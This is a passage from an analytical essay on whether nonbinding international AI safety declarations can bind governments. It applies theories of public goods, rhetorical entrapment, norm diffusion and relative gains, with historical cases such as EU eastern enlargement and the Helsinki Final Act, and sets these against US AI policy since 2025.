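The best reply is that a good can benefit everyone without everyone having to pay for it. A city can require a factory to install filters even though clean air benefits all its residents. The Venice statement called safety a global public good and also demanded that developers prove their most capable models safe, so the language is compatible with specific duties. Blomquist and colleagues add that safety rules for nuclear power, aviation and food were local or national before they became international. Starting at those levels makes it clearer who is responsible. They also argue that negotiating an international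 agreement about a precaution may waste time if a single company can carry it out.

Even so, calling AI safety a global public good doesn't assign any duties. A government can use the phrase to explain how regulating its developers also benefits foreigners or, if it doesn't want to regulate them, to explain why others should act first. This objection is therefore stronger against short political declarations than against the scientists' longer statements, which specify who should do what.

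**Poorer countries may bear unequal burdens.** Safety requirements could delay their access to AI, although they did little to create the danger. Blomquist and colleagues cite critics of climate agreements who argue that the language of global public goods assigns all countries the same responsibility for a problem they did not contribute to equally. A poor country may also care less about rogue AI than about electricity or clinics. Anomaly similarly warns against confusing outcomes that people collectively desire with outcomes that are desirable according to some moral theory. Calling a safety measure a public good does not resolve disagreements between governments about whether its benefits justify its burdens.

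The usual reply is that countries can share a goal without sharing the costs equally. The UN climate convention includes the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". A 1990 amendment to the ozone treaty went further by providing compensation to developing countries for the additional costs of compliance, as Barrett describes in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods. Industrial countries had more to gain from protecting the ozone layer, so they had reason to pay. Similarly, Bengio has proposed that an AI treaty should attract countries in the Global South by giving them some of the benefits of AI advances.

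Rich countries don't always pay as much as the theory suggests. When smallpox was eradicated, they had long been free of the disease and stood to save large sums by ending vaccination, but the poor countries where it remained paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it there. Barrett calls the voluntary contributions from abroad "miserly".

Compensation matters most for weakest-link goods, where one unwilling state can ruin the result for all. Suppose one of the five states in the example would gain only 8 from the safety measure, while the other four would still gain 25 each. It would refuse to pay 10 even if it were certain the others would pay. The other four could make paying worthwhile for it by giving it slightly more than 0.5 each, and each would still have a net gain of more than 14. Without that money, a declaration of common interest would not change the fifth state's decision.

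## The case that nonbinding words can bind states

A state that would rather race than contribute to AI safety will still prefer to race after signing a declaration, but it may act differently if breaking its word has consequences. No court can impose them, but other governments, scientists, journalists and voters sometimes can. Political scientists have described several ways they do this.

### How a government gets trapped

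The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig, in *The Community Trap* (2001), gave the standard account of rhetorical entrapment, the process by which critics use a state's own public statements to press it into acts it would otherwise avoid. It has four steps:

1. A government endorses a principle, either because it believes in it or because endorsing it is cheap and looks good.
2. When the government's interests later point the other way, those who want a different policy cite the principle against its conduct.
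3. The government finds that it cannot contradict the principle openly without losing credibility in a group it wants to belong to.
4. It goes along with the policy, although it still wants what it wanted before.

Whether the government was sincere at the start matters little, because a government that believed in the principle may feel ashamed, and one that endorsed it for show will worry about its reputation. The critics need not be sincere either. Schimmelfennig calls what they do "rhetorical action", the strategic use of arguments based on norms, and many who practise it are pursuing their own interests.

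A government under this kind of pressure will usually argue back. It can play down the principle, reinterpret it, deny that it applies to the case, or appeal to another principle that the same group accepts. Schimmelfennig thinks these tactics have limits, because a clear and consistent principle is hard to reinterpret, and a government that uses principles in obviously inconsistent ways loses the credibility it was trying to protect.

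The theory assumes that governments are partly selfish and partly attached to their community. Shaming can change the behavior only of a government that cares about its standing but has not fully accepted the principle.

### The eastern enlargement of the European Union

Schimmelfennig based his theory on the European Union's decision to admit the former communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe. In the early 1990s, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early and firm commitment to admitting them. The other nine members preferred to put off the decision.

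Most member states had good selfish reasons to resist enlargement. Farm subsidies and aid to poorer regions took up around 80 per cent of the common budget. Spain, Greece, Portugal and Ireland gained most from this spending and would have to share it with countries that were poorer and more agricultural. The candidates produced only 3 per cent of the EU's gross national product but had farmland equal to 44 per cent of the EU's. If the policies stayed the same, the budget would have to grow by between 20 per cent and two-thirds. France also feared that the new members would side with Germany.

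The candidates had little to bargain with. The EU accounted for 40 to 65 per cent of most candidates' trade, while their region averaged no more than 5 per cent of EU members' external trade. The first agreements, concluded in December 1991, reflected this imbalance. They gave the candidates association, a looser tie than membership, which opened trade but protected western producers in farming, textiles, coal and steel, where the candidates were competitive. The texts mentioned membership only as the candidates' own "final objective".

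However, western European governments had been promising a united Europe for decades. The founding treaty of the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, allowed any European state to apply. During the Cold War, members could extend this offer to the communist countries without having to honour it, because those countries could not accept. In 1980 François Mitterrand, later French president and the most prominent sceptic of enlargement, described the existing Community as a second-best version of Europe. In December 1989, a month after the Berlin Wall fell, the members' leaders named "overcoming the divisions of Europe" as their objective.

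The candidates took these statements at face value and quoted them back to the Community. They also pointed out that it had admitted Spain and Portugal largely for political reasons, despite economic difficulties. Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the Community. Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, said it was no good "making fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and opposing trade concessions on Monday. Margaret Thatcher argued that Europeans could not call these countries part of Europe and then refuse them membership. Her government was probably enthusiastic largely because it hoped a wider Community would be a weaker one.

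The reluctant governments had few good replies. They couldn't reject a united, democratic Europe without rejecting the principles on which their own membership rested. They could hardly question the democratic credentials of Václav Havel, the former dissident who had become Czechoslovakia's president. The candidates were not ready, but nobody proposed to admit them at once. The most popular counterargument was that widening the Community would get in the way of deepening it. This might have embarrassed Britain, but Germany and the Commission had always wanted both.

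Enlargement then advanced in steps that were each too small to be worth a public fight. In 1991 France signed treaties with Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia that supported their hopes of joining, but it kept obstructing a commitment by the whole Community. The Hungarian prime minister, József Antall, answered, "I have confidence in the French President's word," which made it more embarrassing for France to back out. The Commission added a sentence to the draft association agreements saying that the agreements would help the candidates towards membership. It had no authority to do so, but no member formally objected. In June 1993, in Copenhagen, the leaders agreed that the associated countries "shall become members" once they met certain conditions. Negotiations with the first five began in March 1998. Eight of the ten associated countries joined in 2004, and the other two in 2007.

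The opponents had not changed their minds. At summit after summit, leaders barely discussed the goal of accession but fought hard over minor trade concessions. They also tried to recover some of their expected losses in the accompanying negotiations on budgets and institutions.

This is the strongest single case for the power of nonbinding words, but part of the argument is by elimination. Schimmelfennig shows that nobody threatened the reluctant members credibly or paid them enough to win them over, and concludes that the arguments made the difference. He concedes that he has no direct evidence of why they gave way and that his main indicator is the absence of open opposition. Governments may also have kept quiet because the costs were years away, and he agrees that this made consent easier. Hubert Védrine, Mitterrand's adviser, offers some support in his memoirs, where he says Mitterrand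 felt he was in a morally awkward position for as long as he resisted.

Later scholars have not settled the matter. *The Three Logics of EU Enlargement*, a working paper for the Spanish institute Elcano, presents interests, identities and arguments as explanations, and says that very little is known about how enlargement works. After Russia invaded Ukraine and enlargement returned to the agenda, Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024), in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, found strong overall support for the theory but warned that populist competitors and the crisis of the liberal order may narrow the cases it applies to. Shaming depends on shared principles, so it should work less well as fewer governments hold them.

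### Leaving no acceptable reply

Krebs and Jackson (2007), in *Twisting tongues and twisting arms*, describe a harsher mechanism called rhetorical coercion. A claimant argues against an opponent in terms that their audience already accepts. If the opponent runs out of replies that the audience would tolerate, it has to concede, even if it finds the argument unconvincing. This can work on any opponent that depends on the audience, including one that feels no loyalty to the claimant's community.

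Their example comes from Israel, where members of the Druze minority serve in the army. Druze leaders argued that citizens who carry the same burden as others should have the same rights. Jewish politicians who had long treated military service as the mark of a good citizen found this hard to answer.

Krebs and Jackson want scholars to study what people say, in what setting and to whom, rather than their motives, which nobody can observe. This advice is useful for studying AI diplomacy because researchers will probably never know whether a president fears losing control of AI, but they can check which excuses he offers in public and whether his audience accepts them.

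### From a few states to most of them

Entrapment and rhetorical coercion work on one government at a time. The norm life cycle, which Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out in 1998, describes how an expectation spreads among many governments. A norm is a shared expectation about how states ought to behave, and in their account it passes through three stages:

- **Emergence.** Committed individuals, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt the norm. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross and campaigned for the rule that armies must spare medical staff and the wounded.
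- **Cascade.** Once enough governments have adopted the norm, others follow quickly. They want to look legitimate, to resemble their peers and to enjoy their esteem.
- **Internalisation.** People stop debating the norm and take it for granted. Few now argue about whether women should vote.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that the tipping point between a norm's emergence and its cascade rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Between 1848 and 1930, twenty states adopted women's suffrage, roughly a third of those then in existence. Another forty-eight adopted it in the next twenty years, many without a domestic suffrage movement. Sixty states supported the ban on anti-personnel landmines in May 1997, and about twice as many did by the end of that year.

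The scientists who met at Ditchley Park and Venice resemble norm entrepreneurs, who, Finnemore and Sikkink observed, often have to create an issue by naming it. Calling safety a "global public good" makes a government's neglect of it a failure towards everybody. The New Delhi declaration's ninety signatories exceed a third of today's UN members, about 64 states, but that count is less encouraging than it looks because the declaration contains no safety norm for them to adopt. The Bletchley Declaration came closer to containing one, but had 28 countries at first.

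It also matters which states adopt a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm would fail in practice without it. The landmine ban spread even though the United States stayed out, because the ban could still protect civilians in many other places. A limit on frontier AI that the United States did not join would leave out most of the leading developers.

Finnemore and Sikkink also cite research suggesting that clear, specific norms spread best. Other scholars they discuss argue that norms against bodily harm to innocent people spread especially well when the causal chain from act to victim is short. A rule against releasing models that help people make pathogens might qualify. A norm against risking loss of control over AI is harder to establish, because the causal chain is long and people disagree about whether loss of control would happen.

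### From promises to practice

Human rights research offers a longer record of what governments do after endorsing a principle. Risse and Sikkink, in *The socialization of international human rights norms into domestic practices*, began with a nonbinding text, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. Eleanor Roosevelt hoped it might become a Magna Carta for all mankind, and governments have since written its principles into treaties.

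Their "spiral model", which they developed with Stephen Ropp in 1999, traces how a repressive government may come to respect such principles. It begins with repression. Domestic critics alert sympathisers abroad, who publicise the abuses, and the government responds with denial, rejecting the criticism as interference. If the pressure continues, it makes tactical concessions, such as freeing a few prisoners. These are meant to quiet critics but give them new statements to cite, so entrapment happens mostly in this phase. The norm then gains prescriptive status, meaning the government treats it as valid in treaties, laws and speeches. In the last phase, the government follows the norm in practice. The phases form a continuum, according to lecture slides from the University of Oslo's *HR* series, so a government may stall between any two of them.

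Risse and Börzel (2012) report in *Human Rights* that later statistical studies found no general tendency for countries to comply after ratifying a human rights treaty, and some scholars suggested that abuses grew worse. In the original case studies, every authoritarian country that improved, except Morocco, did so only when the regime changed and the country democratised. This is a serious limitation for AI, where the hope is that rival governments will restrain themselves without a change of regime.

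Risse and Börzel also corrected the model's assumption that governments under criticism can only make concessions. Some have enough prestige to persuade others to accept a competing account. Asian governments answered Western criticism by appealing to "Asian values", and after the September 2001 attacks the US administration managed for a time to argue that the prohibition of torture did not apply universally.

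### What the trap needs

Taken together, these accounts suggest five conditions under which nonbinding words are likely to constrain a government:

1. The standard is clear enough that the government cannot redefine it.
2. Outsiders can see the breach.
3. The government cares what some audience thinks of it, and that audience cares about the standard.
4. Critics are able to speak to that audience.
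5. The government has no rival principle to hide behind.

All five were largely present in the enlargement case. The membership rules were fairly clear, and everyone could see that the candidates were outside. The reluctant governments cared about their standing in a community they had too much to lose by leaving. Their critics included presidents and the Commission. Appeals to the rival principle of deepening failed because the advocates of enlargement supported it too.

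Risse and Börzel identify another difficulty. A promise is harder to enforce when the government that made it depends on others to keep it. States carry out the death penalty themselves, so others can easily check whether they have stopped. The difficulty matters especially for AI because private companies build most frontier models, and a government that promises safe AI is promising to change those companies' behaviour. There are few such companies, which makes this more manageable than, say, changing how millions of families treat their children.

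### A hypothetical case under the Bletchley Declaration

At Bletchley, governments resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. Suppose a signatory's AI safety institute tests a new model and finds that it could guide a novice through most of the work of making a dangerous pathogen. The developer wants to release it anyway because a foreign competitor is about to release a similar one, and the government allows it. Whether the signatory is a democracy or a one-party state, critics would cite the Bletchley sentence.

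The standard is too vague in both countries. The government has already identified and understood the risk, which is most of what the sentence calls for. It can say that it met the rest by considering intervention and judging it inappropriate. Critics can call this a bad decision, but they cannot show that the government broke a promise.

In a democracy the breach would probably become public eventually, because somebody might leak the test results or a parliamentary committee might question the head of the institute. But institutes often test models under confidentiality agreements, so the public may learn of the danger only after the release. In a one-party state the report could stay inside a ministry. Outsiders would then have to discover the danger by testing the released model, which is easiest if the developer has let anyone download it.

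The democratic government would have several audiences, including voters, parliament and allied governments. Voters may matter less than expected. The EU's eastern enlargement was never very popular, and no government had to fear losing an election for opposing it, so the pressure came from other governments. For AI, that pressure would come from the other signatories at Bletchley. They share far less than EU members do, with no common budget, court or Commission, and a government that disappoints them can still attend the next summit.

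Risse and Börzel would expect shame to work less well on the one-party state, because its institutions do not rest on the principles that critics invoke. Rewards and sanctions may work better, although a state as powerful as China or Russia can withstand a lot of material pressure. A one-party state may still care a lot about its reputation, especially if it wants a larger role in the world. China, for example, wants to lead developing countries, but many of their governments want access to AI first and might welcome the release.

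The largest difference is in who can criticize the government publicly. The democracy has opposition politicians, independent scientists and a press. Such critics have already used AI pledges in this way, as when British parliamentarians wrote to Google DeepMind. Scientists in the one-party state might warn officials privately, but publicly accusing the government of bad faith would be dangerous. That leaves foreigners, whom the government can dismiss as agents of a rival. In the spiral model, foreign pressure succeeds largely because people inside the country take it up.

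**Both governments can draw on competing principles.** The Bletchley signatories also endorsed "pro-innovation" regulation and the wide enjoyment of AI's benefits. The democratic government could say that holding back the model would only let a less careful foreign company take the market. The one-party state could cite its right to development, and either could appeal to national security.

So the trap fails in both countries. The democracy has the critics and at least some of the audience, and the main problem there is the text. A better text would also help in the one-party state, but not enough to make the trap work.

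### Wording that would repair it

A sentence that could trap the democratic government might read as follows:

> Before a developer in its territory releases a model trained with more than the agreed amount of computing power, each signatory will publish the model's score on the biological weapons tests listed in the annex. If the score exceeds the annex's limit, the signatory will prevent the release until a new test puts the score below the limit. Signatories will make no exceptions for commercial or strategic advantage.

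The declaration would still be nonbinding, but the government in the example could no longer say that it had done what was appropriate. It would have to block the model, release it with a published score showing that it should have blocked the model, or release it without publishing a score, which anyone could notice. The declaration's last sentence removes the most convenient excuse for withholding the score, because publishing the score without the details of the tests would not help somebody make the pathogen.

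The one-party state could still falsify the score. The text might invite scientists nominated by all signatories to observe the tests and publish their disagreements. A government would find it harder to dismiss a panel it had helped appoint than a foreign newspaper, although no wording can make it care about the panel's opinion. The International AI Safety Report, which has a government-nominated advisory panel, is a partial precedent.

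Better wording also makes signatures harder to get. A government that expects to be held to its words may refuse to sign, and a democracy has a particular reason to hesitate, since the same sentence would constrain it more than a rival without a free press. The enlargement case suggests starting with smaller commitments, since Schimmelfennig found that the early ones were easier to accept because they were mostly symbolic. Governments might first agree only to publish scores, without committing to act on them, and negotiate limits later, when any that refused would have to explain why a known danger should have no limit.

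Entrapment can also work against safety. If China restricted its most capable open models because they were dangerous, developing countries could cite its promises of equal access against it. China would then be using the safety principle to excuse breaking those promises. It cares what these countries think, and several of them belong to the organisation it founded.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

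Campaigners have tried to use the existing pledges as a basis for firmer rules. They launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement. They wanted these limits to build on and enforce existing global frameworks and AI companies' voluntary commitments.

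This is close to what norm entrepreneurs do when a norm is emerging. The signatories took general promises from governments and companies and asked for versions specific enough that someone could break them. The deadline was also useful, because outsiders can tell whether governments have met it. But the call left governments to negotiate the limits, so it didn't supply the clear standard that the earlier declarations lacked. The red lines that scientists had drafted in Beijing in 2024 were more specific.

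Days later, on 24 September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. This did not contradict the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories had promised cooperation but had not mentioned red lines or central control. He also spoke for a different administration from the one that had signed it. Mitterrand had to answer for his own words about Europe, but a newly elected government can disown its predecessor's. One-party states have less of this excuse, although fewer people can hold them to what they said.

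The New Delhi declaration, five months after the call, did not include the idea. Xi Jinping's remarks on loss of control in July 2026 came closer to the campaigners' concerns, but he left the measures to each government. By the autumn of 2026 governments had not agreed on any red lines. The campaigners had a prominent platform and many people willing to speak, but the earlier pledges contained little that a government would be embarrassed to contradict.

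## The case that the declarations are only words

The Bletchley text was too vague for anyone to hold a government to it. Sceptics doubt that more precise wording would help much, because they regard the declarations as cheap talk, statements that governments can make and break without consequence.

### Signing what a government already meant to do

Governments keep most of their international agreements most of the time. In the early 1990s a group of scholars took this as good news. They argued that states that break agreements usually do so because the text is unclear or they lack the means to comply, so agreements seldom need penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that the record proves little, because states choose what to sign and can easily comply with a treaty that only forbids what they would not have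 done anyway.

They proposed judging an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. The more a state gives up, the more it can gain by cheating while the others comply, so deep agreements need stronger punishments than shallow ones, which need hardly any. Someone who studies mostly shallow agreements will therefore find high compliance and few punishments, and may wrongly conclude that a deep agreement would also work without punishments.

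At the New Delhi summit, for example, Michael Kratsios, who headed the American delegation, said that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios, 2026). The United States still signed the summit's declaration, which it could do because the declaration called for nothing it opposed. Even full American compliance would therefore not show whether the declaration had any effect.

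Selection makes an effect hard to measure, but it doesn't prove there is none. Scholars have debated this problem over an International Monetary Fund rule under which governments promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted the rule tended to follow it. Jana von Stein answered in 2005 that much of the apparent effect came from the kind of government that accepts such a rule. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that had been similar before some of them accepted the rule, and still found an effect.

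The selection argument also assumes that a government's intentions do not change after it signs. Western European governments did not plan to admit Poland when they promised a united Europe during the Cold War, but they were later held to that promise. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in a 1998 article that an agreement can become deeper if it starts with the most willing states and admits others later. By that reasoning, the ten countries that discussed model testing at Bletchley were a more promising start than the ninety that signed in New Delhi.

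### Keeping the principle and breaking it

Stephen Krasner's *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999) describes how states endorsed the rule against interfering in each other's internal affairs for centuries while continually violating it. Rulers invoked the rule or broke it depending on their interests. In 1878, for example, the European powers made religious equality a condition of recognising Romania's independence. Romania accepted the condition but then gave citizenship to very few of its Jews.

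Krasner distinguishes between doing what is appropriate and doing what brings the best consequences. Inside an organisation, superiors and settled roles keep the two fairly close together. Between states, principles contradict each other, no authority decides which one applies, and some states are much stronger than others, so states usually act on consequences. They keep the principle because it is still useful in speeches. Krasner thinks states can live with this gap between words and conduct indefinitely, which directly challenges the theory of rhetorical entrapment, since that theory assumes the gap is embarrassing.

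AI diplomacy has many gaps between what states say and what they do. In September 2025 Russia's representative told the Security Council that racing ahead of rivals without comparable work on safety could threaten humanity's existence (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). He then argued that the Council was the wrong place to discuss most of the subject, and dismissed the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris meetings as exclusive clubs. In November 2026 Russia brought its own resolution on AI to a UN committee. The Russian news site CNews (2026) reports that the resolution calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system and that North Korea co-sponsored it.

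Defenders of declarations reply that hypocrisy works only while others are willing to ignore it. Henry Farrell and Martha Finnemore argued in *The End of Hypocrisy* (2013) that leaks of American secrets had made US hypocrisy harder to ignore, because allies who had privately known what the US was doing could no longer pretend not to. AI companies employ many people who might expose a government's broken promise by leaking, though leaks are much less likely in a one-party state.

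EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the Russian draft passed by only 79 votes to 57 after the United States and the European Union objected, even though it would bind nobody as a General Assembly resolution. Their opposition is puzzling if governments can break their word without consequence, because they would then have no reason to refuse to give it. The objectors seem to have thought the words could be used against them later, or at least that Russia would gain some prestige from them. The second explanation is compatible with the view that declarations are only words, since a "no" vote has few consequences too.

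### When the lead matters more than the harm

Suppose that governments are sincere and agree completely about the danger. They may still fail to cooperate. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco argued that a state has to worry about what a rival might do with its gains, because no higher authority will protect it. It therefore looks at the gap between them as well as at its own result. He wrote this as

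*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is the state's own payoff, *W* is the rival's, and *k* measures how much the state cares about the gap.

The formula shows why agreement on a shared risk may change nothing. Suppose the rival holds back, and racing would give a state a lead worth 5 but raise the expected harm from an accident by 12 for each side. The racer ends up with 5 − 12 = −7 and the rival with −12, a gap of 5, so *U* = −7 + 5*k*. If both hold back, each gets 0. A state that ignores the gap (*k* = 0) will therefore hold back, but one with *k* above 1.4 will race, even though it knows that racing leaves it worse off. The harm doesn't affect the gap because it falls equally on both sides, while the lead increases both the racer's own payoff and the gap.

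In the earlier example of five states and one safety measure, a state raced because it expected to gain. Here it races even if it loses, as long as its rival loses more. A declaration that everyone shares the risk repeats what both sides already believe and does not change *k*.

A rule that slows everyone down tends to help whoever is behind, so the leader should dislike limits and the follower should praise them. The Security Council debates roughly fit this pattern. In September 2025, China's representative wanted the UN to play a central role and objected to barriers against Chinese technology, while the American representative rejected global governance. A year later, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing position served an attempt by "some major powers" to preserve their technological superiority, CNews reports. Donald Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead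 of China and intended to stay there.

But the United States' lead alone can't explain why its language changed, because it was also ahead when it signed the declarations at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. A sceptic can answer that the Biden administration restricted exports of AI technology during the same period. On this view, both administrations tried to keep the lead, and the earlier one also talked about shared risk.

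Other scholars have found limits to Grieco's argument. Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that concern about relative gains matters most between two states and weakens quickly as more states take part. His finding does little to ease that concern for frontier AI, where two countries dominate. Robert Powell argued in the same year that a gap matters only if one side can use it against the other, for instance by attacking. Some safety measures clearly create no such gap. For example, if both countries keep pathogen designs away from terrorists, neither becomes more dangerous to the other.

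Whether a state races also depends on the size of the danger. If the expected loss from the accident in the example rises from 12 to 50, a state races only if *k* is above 9. If the expected loss is below 5, it races even if it doesn't care about the gap. Two governments can thus sign the same sentence about shared risk and behave differently because one thinks the risk is small.

### The American position since 2025

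*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the Trump administration's stance partly to doubt that AI poses large-scale risks and partly to its aim of making American technology the world's standard. The administration's own account includes both reasons, along with some arguments unrelated to rivalry.

Vice President JD Vance gave the first full version in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety, according to the transcript *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025). He argued that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and that it would protect large companies from smaller ones. He said governments should therefore ask who would benefit when an incumbent asks for safety rules. He also accused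 authoritarian governments of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and military intelligence, and promised to close off their access. But he added that concerns about safety had not all gone "out the window". He objected to rules that restrict AI and wanted international rules that would encourage it.

At the Security Council that September, Kratsios rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). The Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, noted a change of tone. His main reason was political liberty. He argued that broad regulation encourages centralisation, which makes it more likely that somebody will use AI for tyranny and conquest. He also called existential risk an ideological fixation, along with social equity and "climate catastrophism", and said that progress depended on free citizens, prudent statesmen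 and sovereign nations.

In New Delhi, Kratsios added that AI governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He compared AI to nuclear power, which in his view could have brought abundance but went largely unused for decades because of fear. He thought a focus on speculative risks would also keep developing countries out of the AI economy. He advised them not to join international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Instead, he offered American systems that they could own and run within their borders, loans from American development agencies, and technical volunteers from the Peace Corps.

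Trump was less dismissive of the dangers in November 2026, when he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. But he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026).

Several of these reasons are serious. Yoshua Bengio disagrees with the administration about almost everything else here, but he also fears that AI will concentrate power. Large companies can afford compliance costs that would ruin a start-up, and many governments put access to AI first.

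This argument is weakest on harm that crosses borders. A government that sets its own rules for AI in hospitals still cannot decide alone whether a foreign model helps someone attack its power grid. The American speeches treat danger from abroad mainly as hostile governments acquiring AI, which leaves out accidents and crimes that begin in friendly countries. Axios warned that after an AI disaster, the United States might be outside any global agreement on how to respond.

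Kratsios's choice between symbolism and surrender also leaves out intermediate agreements. For example, governments could promise each other to publish test scores and block models that fail, without needing a central body. They would give up some freedom of action, as any worthwhile promise requires.

### Pax Silica

The administration's alternative is Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace"), a partnership to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. It began in December 2025, when the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain signed a nonbinding declaration. By the end of its second summit, in June 2026, it had 24 signatories, including the EU, according to Tanner and colleagues.

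At that summit the United States and 34 others also signed a joint statement on AI. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs the partnership, as saying that "Governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction." He urged countries to seek "innovation sovereignty", which he defined as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, rather than try to build every part of the supply chain at home.

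The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports pro-innovation regulation, joint research on energy and chips, exports of AI systems to partner countries, and private investment across borders. It does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". It lists what the signatories "aim to", "plan to", "seek to" and "endeavor to" do, so it is about as easy to keep as the Bletchley Declaration. It is therefore rather symbolic too, although a government that produced it dismisses symbolic international efforts.

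Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, defends the partnership but reports that critics call it nonbinding, unfocused and too centred on the United States. It does have some funding. Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026), a hostile account, mentions a $250 million State Department fund and a planned 4,000-acre industrial zone in the Philippines. Tanner and colleagues describe a pilot project with Panama's ports and customs to speed up shipments of chips and minerals. Selection can easily explain all this, because the members already want secure supplies and each gains from providing them.

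In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. They agreed that economic security is fundamental to national security and planned five working groups, including one on AI security and resilience. The accompanying announcement calls the protection of sensitive technologies "a shared endeavor" that no nation can manage alone.

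These phrases resemble those of the AI safety declarations, but the partners mean to share security among themselves, whereas Palme's common security required including the adversary. The partnership is closer to a club good than a public good, since members can keep others out. Helberg made its concern for relative gains explicit in December 2025, when he said he wanted a competitive edge "so steep, so insurmountable that no adversary or competitor can scale it", as Mother Jones quotes him.

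### When the language does harm

Some critics go further and argue that talk of shared risk makes matters worse, partly because it can take the place of action. A summit gives ministers something to announce, and the public may assume that somebody is dealing with the problem. A new declaration can also displace an old promise, as the Paris statement did with the Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds.

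In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui found some evidence that international commitments can be only words. Governments often ratified human rights treaties for appearance's sake, and their conduct sometimes got worse afterwards. But they also found that links to international civil society improved conduct, which suggests that empty promises do harm mainly where nobody can use them to hold governments to account.

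Governments can also use the language of shared risk to justify an AI race. If a technology endangers all of humanity, a government can argue that it must develop it before a less responsible rival does, and the more frightening the declaration, the stronger that argument becomes. Vance came close to making it in Paris. He described holding a sabre that had belonged to Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution, and compared AI to such weapons, which are dangerous in the wrong hands and "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". A rival that considers itself the responsible party will draw the same conclusion.

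Since 2025, the US administration has dropped most of the language of shared risk and competed just as hard. This partly answers the charge that such language serves as an excuse for the AI race, since the race evidently continues without it. Dropping the language also left critics with fewer official statements to quote. The charge that declarations replace action is harder to answer, because nobody can observe what ministers would have done with the time they spent on them.

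### Where the predictions differ

Sceptics and defenders both expect vague texts to attract many signatures and change very little, so the record of New Delhi doesn't show which side is right. They disagree about what to expect when commitments are less comfortable for signatories.

| Situation | If the declarations are only words | If nonbinding words can bind |
|---|---|---|
| Similar states, of which only some sign | Both groups act alike once their earlier plans are taken into account | Signatories take on burdens they had not planned |
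| A specific text replaces a vague one | Only states that already meet the standard sign, and nothing else changes | Fewer states sign, but some of them change course to comply |
| Critics expose a broken promise | The government shrugs and keeps repeating the principle | It makes excuses at first and then concessions |
| The country that is behind catches up | It stops asking for limits | It finds its earlier appeals hard to abandon |
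| A safety measure would cost the leader its lead | The leader refuses, whatever it has signed | The leader sometimes accepts, and cites the text when it does |

The last row is the hardest test for the defenders, because it calls for restraint towards a rival. The first row could most weaken the sceptics' case, because selection could not explain the result if signatories regularly took burdensome steps that they had not planned and that similar states that had not signed did not take.

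## What nonbinding declarations achieved in other fields

Governments have made nonbinding promises about human rights, weapons, hacking and vaccines, and some of these were uncomfortable to keep. The New Delhi declaration required almost nothing, so the promises in these other fields are a better test of what nonbinding declarations can achieve.

### The Helsinki Final Act

In August 1975 the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every European country signed the Helsinki Final Act. The Soviet leaders wanted it mainly because it accepted Europe's postwar borders. In exchange they endorsed principles that included respect for human rights. They had some reason to think this would constrain them little. The signatories also endorsed nonintervention in each other's internal affairs, and most observers expected that principle to prevail if the two conflicted (LeBlanc 2002, in a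 review of *The Helsinki Effect*).

Dissidents then treated the Final Act's human rights provisions as a promise. In May 1976, the physicist Yuri Orlov and others founded a group in Moscow to document Soviet violations, and in January 1977 the Czechoslovak dissidents of Charter 77 cited the Final Act. Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the Final Act gave opposition forces a common platform and contributed directly to the end of communism in the Eastern bloc.

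The immediate result for the dissidents was prison. The Soviet police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and the Moscow group disbanded in 1982. *Symbolic Politics and the Cold War* (Snyder, 2009) describes how, after the first review meeting in Belgrade in 1977 and 1978, the diplomatic process looked secure, with a second meeting due in Madrid in 1980, but repression had made the outlook for the monitoring groups much bleaker. Helsinki Watch, an American organisation that later became Human Rights Watch, took up the work from outside. The review meetings gave it fixed dates on which governments had to discuss their conduct in front of one another, which most declarations do not provide.

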